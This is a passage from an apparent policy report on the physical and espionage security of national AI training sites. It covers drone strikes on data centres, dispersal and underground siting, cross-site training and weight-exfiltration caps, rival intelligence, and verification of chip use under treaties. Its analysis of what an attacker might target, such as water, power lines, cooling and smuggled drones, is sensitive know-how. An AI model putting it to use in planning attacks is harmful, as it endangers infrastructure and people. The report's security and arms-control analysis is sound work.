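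The chip halls are the most expensive part to lose. Clancy and Naugle use an Epoch AI estimate of $24 billion for the whole New Carlisle site. Epoch AI found that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so rebuilding should take roughly two years at most if the owner can buy the chips. A country under export controls might wait much longer.

### Computing as a national resource that a rival can reduce

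Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the American nuclear weapons programme. Their study models how countries compete for computing power and how one country might reduce another's.

They start with a cabinet of 32 chips, which they rate at 128 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second). They then add up the cabinets in each data centre, then the data centres in the country, to get a national total in zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a million petaFLOPS). New Carlisle comes to 1.89 zettaFLOPS, counting 4 petaFLOPS for each H100-equivalent. That is about four times the rate used in Chinese official statistics, so the two totals aren't comparable.

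The model is a diagram of causes and effects. More computing increases the demand for chips, electricity, water and skilled staff, and a shortage of any one of them holds back growth until new investment takes effect. The easiest way to slow a rival with plenty of chips might therefore be limiting its water or electricity. The same diagram applies to both countries, and each can build up its own resources while trying to reduce the other's.

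Clancy and Naugle divide attacks into direct and indirect methods. Direct, or kinetic, methods are physical strikes, such as Iran's drone attacks on data centres. Indirect methods include cyberattacks, interference with space systems, economic coercion, diplomacy and information campaigns. A rival might, for instance, inflame local anger about a data centre or the power and water projects that supply it.

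The study helps identify what a rival might attack, but it doesn't settle whether concentration makes the attack easier. It measures national power by a country's total computing, so 40% at one site counts the same as 40% spread across eight. It has no numerical simulation yet, so it can't predict how much damage an attack would do. It also leaves out poisoned training data, tampered chips and efficiency improvements, and it assumes from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power.

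### Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. The sites' guards, fences and alarms can keep out intruders but can't stop a drone.

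Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one can fail without taking down the others. The zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other. The first strikes badly impaired two of the three Emirati zones and affected some services in the third, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The strikes disrupted storage, databases and rented servers.

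Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September Amazon said it had tried every option and couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, Amazon still hadn't restored access in Bahrain or parts of the Emirates. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

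Most customers had moved to other regions before the Bahrain region went down. They could do this because the sites were online or they had backups elsewhere. A project that kept all its weights inside one airgapped building would have neither protection, and could lose the model along with the chips. Its staff could send copies of the checkpoints to another secure site by courier, but they would then have to guard two places.

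The attacks changed the Emirates' plans for a much larger site, a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with extra protection, but the rest will probably become a network of data centres across the country. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this to people familiar with the project. Officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to being final.

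EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs and new Iranian threats.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Amazon's Gulf sites ran ordinary cloud services, but the Russian technology company Yandex trains its own AI models. Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026. Yandex has six data centres in Russia, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, while Kaluga lost only part of its infrastructure, so one successful attack doesn't always disable a whole site.

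Yandex had three supercomputers for training AI, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. Sasovo had 71% of their combined capacity, according to performance figures in volny.centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. Keeping the third machine in another region protected it for at most three days. A financial analyst told Reuters that Yandex could move some work to its other data centres, but would lose that option if the attacks continued, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

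The extent of the damage to the supercomputers is unclear. The Russian opposition outlet T-invariant claims that all three are out of action. According to its investigation, relayed in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), the sites cooled their servers with outside air and drew in soot from the fires. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips under sanctions could take years. Yandex hasn't confirmed any of this. The drones at Sasovo may also have been aimed at the factory next door, which supplies the Russian defence industry, rather than at the data centre.

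### How well the defences work

Air defence is expensive compared with the weapons it has to stop. Someone quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* judges that no above-ground data centre can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles.

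Saudi Arabia has spent decades guarding a few enormous oil sites, and attacks still get through. In 2019 drones and missiles hit the Abqaiq processing plant and an oilfield, briefly cutting the country's oil output by about half. On 25 November 2026 the Saudi-led coalition said it had destroyed four drones at the Ras Tanura refinery, but footage appeared to show smoke rising from the site, according to The National's *Saudi defences destroy drones in Ras Tanura as footage shows smoke* (2026). Oil sites burn more easily than data centres, but the Abqaiq attack shows how much a country can lose when one site handles so much of its output.

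The largest American sites are much farther from hostile borders than those in the Gulf, which protects them from short-range drones launched across a border, but distance is a weaker defence than it used to be. Bisnow notes that Ukraine has repeatedly hit targets more than a thousand miles inside Russia, and has also smuggled short-range drones into Russia and launched them from there. An attacker could likewise smuggle drones into Indiana. Any government behind such an attack would risk war with the United States, and that risk probably protects American sites more than distance does.

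Dispersal works best against an attacker with few weapons or little time. Amazon's zones were separate enough to survive an ordinary fire or power cut, but all were within range of the same campaign. Yandex's sites were in three different regions, and Ukraine still reached them within four days. A country that disperses its chips also has to defend more places, and may be able to afford good air defences at only some of them.

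Spare capacity is much cheaper with small sites. A country with eight equal sites can cover the loss of one by building a ninth, which adds 12.5% to its costs, while a country with a single large site has to build another just as large, which doubles its costs. The spare chips could do less urgent work until a strike. At present, however, Axios reports that the Pentagon and other American security agencies would struggle to replace lost computing capacity, particularly in wartime.

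### Putting a gigawatt underground

Burying a site is the most obvious way to protect it from missiles. Builders have put data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, but Reuters gives no sizes for them, and public figures for a fair comparison with a gigawatt training site are hard to find. These data centres therefore don't prove that a gigawatt site would fit underground.

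The computers themselves might fit. Clancy and Naugle estimate that New Carlisle needs about 54,000 square metres of floor at 751 megawatts. At the same density, a gigawatt would need about 72,000 square metres, or roughly ten football pitches. The estimate is rough because they treat every chip as an H100 in a standard cabinet. The original Emirati plan allowed 5.2 square kilometres of land per gigawatt, about 70 times as much. Much of the difference is presumably power and cooling equipment, roads and empty ground.

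A buried site would still need power lines at the surface, along with large cooling equipment to release a gigawatt of heat. An attacker could stop training by hitting these, even if the chips stayed intact. Burying only the chips would still help, because the owner could resume training after replacing the equipment outside.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects building underground to raise costs significantly. *Superintelligence Strategy* says enlarging a buried site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. At Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time, the largest site grows tenfold in about two years, so a buried site might be too small by the time it is finished. Burial makes more sense for a site that runs finished models or stores copies of the weights. The Emirates are considering something similar for their most sensitive data.

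### Why isolated sites can't easily train together

A country could avoid much of this problem if dispersed sites could train one model together. It could then use most of its chips in one run without concentrating them in a single target. Clancy and Naugle cite an Epoch AI projection that one site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, while a network totalling 2 to 45 gigawatts could support 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰. The network's upper limit is almost seven times higher because it can draw power from many places. The largest run in their data for 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

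These are projections, and no company seems to have published results in 2026 from a frontier-scale run across distant sites. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that distance delays communication between chips, so splitting up a cluster usually yields less useful computing for the same money and makes training take longer.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by having the sites exchange updates less often, as the SL5 drafters suggest doing by courier. If each update is 10 terabytes, the same size as the model, and a training step takes 30 seconds, then exchanging updates after every step would require each site to send 333 gigabytes a second. Exchanging them every 500 steps, or about every four hours, would reduce this to about 670 megabytes a second, which is well within the capacity of modern fibre.

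That is still about 500 times the cap of 1.3 megabytes a second, the rate at which stealing the model would take 90 days. Even if engineers compressed every update to a hundredth of its size, the link would need five times the cap. An owner who removes the cap to allow joint training has to rely on the encryption and on whoever guards the cables.

A state that fears missiles more than spies may accept the greater risk of espionage and train across many sites. Otherwise, it will probably keep each large run at one site and send a checkpoint to a distant vault every day. A strike on that site could then destroy the chips and delay the next model by months, but it would erase only about a day of training.

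## What rivals can see and how they can respond

A country can't hide a gigawatt training site, so its rivals can learn a good deal about the building. But an airgap and siloed staff can hide most of what the site produces, which leaves rivals to choose a response while knowing little about the AI inside.

### What shows from outside

Epoch AI can estimate a site's power fairly well from satellite images of land clearance, new power lines and cooling equipment. A government with infrared satellites could probably do better by measuring the heat leaving a site, even a buried one.

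Chip purchases are another clue, because few companies make the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that export nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 worldwide. The governments of those few AI suppliers can therefore learn roughly how many chips a country has bought. They know less about chips the country smuggles in or makes itself.

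Rivals can also notice when researchers move to a guarded site, because those researchers stop publishing and attending conferences. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Withholding results, as Szilard had asked Fermi to do, kept useful information from the Germans, but it also let Flerov infer that the Americans had something to hide.

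One large site is easier to find than the same chips spread across many small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that better software will let many sites train a model together. It favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for buildings.

### What isolation hides

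Rivals currently learn how good a company's models are by using them. Governments don't always make full use of this access. Remler found that by June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, with delays of weeks or months. If a model never left a sealed site, a foreign government couldn't test it at all.

A sealed site also hides its training methods and its purpose. The same facility could be used to train a system that designs weapons or one that designs drugs. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use what the chips were doing if the state was trying to deceive observers.

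In a hypothetical example, two countries each build a one-gigawatt site. Site A has newer chips and uses most of them to train new models. Its training methods are also about a year ahead of Site B's, which by Aschenbrenner's estimate makes each chip three times as productive. Site B mostly runs finished models for government offices.

| | Site A | Site B | What an outsider can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
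| Power | 1 gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | A good estimate |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | A rough estimate from purchases |
| Share of chips training new models | 80% | 40% | Very little |
| Productivity of the methods | 3 | 1 | Very little |
| Effective training capacity | 2,400,000 | 160,000 | Very little |

Site A has 15 times the effective training capacity of Site B, although they look much the same from above. A rival that knew exactly how many chips each site had bought could still misjudge their training capacity by a factor of six. If its military planners prepare for the worst, they will assume that every gigawatt site has Site A's capacity.

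### The missile gap

American planners made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. A US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts relied heavily on estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry was capable of building. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

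Satellite photographs then showed that there was no such gap. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably even lower. Kennedy had already sped up American missile programmes. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

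A sealed AI site could lead a rival to the same kind of overestimate, but better photographs wouldn't correct it. Analysts could count launchers in photographs, but a photograph of a data centre shows only its size, which the rival already knows. To correct the overestimate, the rival would need someone inside or the owner's cooperation.

A rival could also make the opposite error and mistake Site A for Site B, and it might find out only when the owner used what the site had produced. The owner might welcome that mistake. Unlike Khrushchev, who wanted to look stronger than he was, a country that feared sabotage of its AI project would have reason to look weaker.

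The United States was also well ahead in 1961, so its mistake was expensive but didn't threaten its survival. A country that is behind and overestimates the leader might think it has no time to catch up, and attack.

### The options

Building a matching site makes sense for a country that has enough time and enough chips, power and researchers to use it. Chips are usually the hardest of these to get. A country that builds a Site A in response to what was really a Site B has spent tens of billions of dollars on a lead it didn't need. Its rival will see the new site going up and face the same uncertainty.

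A rival whose hackers can no longer reach the network can recruit people who work at the site. This suits a rival that mainly wants methods, which an insider can memorize. The rival has to recruit quickly once it sees construction start, because a spy who is already inside may keep their access when the project silos its staff, whereas a rival that waits will have far fewer people to approach.

Spies can also keep a rival from overestimating a site. An insider at Site B could report that the site is mostly used to answer questions from ministries, and a rival that believed this might not build a site of its own. A country that keeps a harmless site perfectly secret can't reassure rivals this way.

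Hiring researchers openly is cheaper than running spies, and it works best when strict rules drive researchers away from the sealed project or keep foreigners out of it. A rival can offer them good pay, plenty of chips and freedom to publish. Their knowledge can go out of date within months, so the rival gains most if it can use it at once. The sealed project's government can restrict its researchers' travel, as China reportedly has with some DeepSeek staff, but this could discourage others from joining.

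Restricting a rival's chip supply works if the country doing it controls a production step that the rival can't replace. It slows the rival's expansion, but chips already installed keep running. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has acknowledged the drawback that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

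The target may also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Both sides shelved these measures under a truce that now runs to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China threatened countermeasures again after the American chip rules of 16 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

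Relying on open models is the cheapest option, and it suits a country that can accept being several months behind. It works only as long as someone keeps publishing good models. If the leading countries kept their best models closed, and China went ahead with its proposed export licences for weights, open models might fall further behind. They also carry security risks. Remler reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

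Negotiation makes sense when both sides would rather hold back than race and each can check on the other. A rival may also negotiate just to learn more about a site. Even a limited agreement to disclose how many chips the site holds would help the rival estimate what the site could do.

### How the choice depends on the country

A near-equal rival can use all of these options. China is the obvious example, since its best open models trail American ones by four to eight months on most measures. A rival that close has time to find out what a sealed site is for before matching it, unless it expects a sudden leap in AI. It also has more to bargain with, since China can withhold minerals just as the United States can withhold chips. But it is the country most likely to consider sabotage, because it has the means and the most to lose.

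A country far behind the leader would usually waste money by building a site to match the leader's. Suppose it has 50,000 H100-equivalents in total and the leader has a million at one site. At Epoch AI's doubling time of seven months, the follower's total is about two and a half years behind that one site. If it pooled its chips to train a model, the result would be far behind a foreign open model that it could download for free. It would do better to use its chips to adapt and run open models, and to hire a few researchers who can judge which models are safe to use. It can't restrict the leader's supplies unless it produces something scarce.

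An ally has little reason to sabotage a friendly project and more reason to worry about being left out. Some allies can ask for access to the models in exchange for supplies the project needs. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies make essential parts of advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Belfield proposes a joint project that the United States would lead and run with its allies and private companies. The project could do the largest training runs at highly secure sites. He thinks other countries would see it as more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national project or one led by big technology companies. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually and later make agreements with adversaries. More countries would have a say in how the project used its AI, but more governments would also have to vet staff and guard secrets.

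KJZZ reports that in November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. If his government enforces this, allies will be less able to offer land and electricity in exchange for access.

### Checking a site under an agreement

States could agree to limit training, to keep certain models inside guarded sites, or only to declare how many chips they have. Scher and Thiergart explain how each side could check that the other is complying. They assume that leaders seriously want an agreement but that a well-resourced state might still try to cheat. Thiergart later led the drafting of the SL5 standard, so she has worked on both how to seal sites and how to inspect them.

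Inspectors could start by counting chips, which requires no new technology. They would visit declared data centres, compare the chips with purchase records, and install cameras to check that none were removed. A single large site would need only one inspection team, and fewer governments would have to agree to inspections than if the chips were spread across several countries. A well-secured site should also have good equipment records and few entrances to watch.

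Future chips could report their location by exchanging signals with servers in several known places. The delays would show roughly where each chip was. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. This method also needs an outside connection, which an airgapped site doesn't have. Inspectors would have to visit the site in person unless the owner allowed a carefully limited link.

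Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. Inspectors could address this by accounting for enough of a site's computing time that the rest would be too little for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations, the training threshold in China's proposed export rules, and each H100 delivered 40% of its theoretical speed, a run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with a million H100s could finish it in three days. Over a year, the site would provide almost 8.8 billion chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2% of them to rule out one such run. If the limit were 10²⁷, they would have to account for about 92%.

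These percentages would be the same if the million chips were spread over ten sites, but inspectors would need ten teams and would have to check that the sites weren't each contributing a small part of the same run. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring for this reason.

Inspectors could check what a site says it did by repeating a sample of the work elsewhere and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the methods, and none exists yet. Alternatively, a tamper-resistant processor fitted beside each chip could record parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

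Checking a site that only runs finished models is easier. Inspectors could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could still run models but couldn't efficiently share a large training run, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code. Hardening the site would also help, because inspectors can watch every copy of the model in one place if its weights can't leave.

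Other arms agreements have used an older method, interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people and three on devices in or attached to the chips. It adds that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Siloing would weaken the checks that rely on people, because a worker who knows only one small task may not realize that the project has broken an agreement.

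Getting inspectors into a sealed site may be the harder problem, because the site exists partly to keep out the foreign state that would send them. An inspector could plant a device, recruit a member of staff or note where a bomb would do most damage. A government that runs the site can refuse a visit on national security grounds, whereas it could order a private company to admit inspectors. Inspectors could begin in places where they would learn less, such as the loading bay and the power supply, and let jointly tested equipment monitor the chip halls. That would be enough to verify the number of chips, but not how the owner used them.

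Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, but only with strong political support and some access to each other's sites. Most of the technical methods would take years to develop. A government that might want an agreement later could reserve space for monitoring equipment while building a site, and keep records of its chips from the start.

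### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange for November.

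According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report, Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. China's public summary did not include these topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Nor had they announced a separate date for the November exchange.

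After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The same week, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

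Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of talks on AI safety had probably fallen since September. She cited a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and divisions in Washington that left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

None of these public statements mentions training sites, chip counts or inspections. The closest topic is testing models before release, which wouldn't cover a model that a government never meant to release. The incident channel could still help if something went wrong at a sealed site. If a Chinese training site lost power and its managers suspected American sabotage, a quick denial from Washington might prevent retaliation. But China would have to reveal that the site had failed, and would need some reason to believe the denial.
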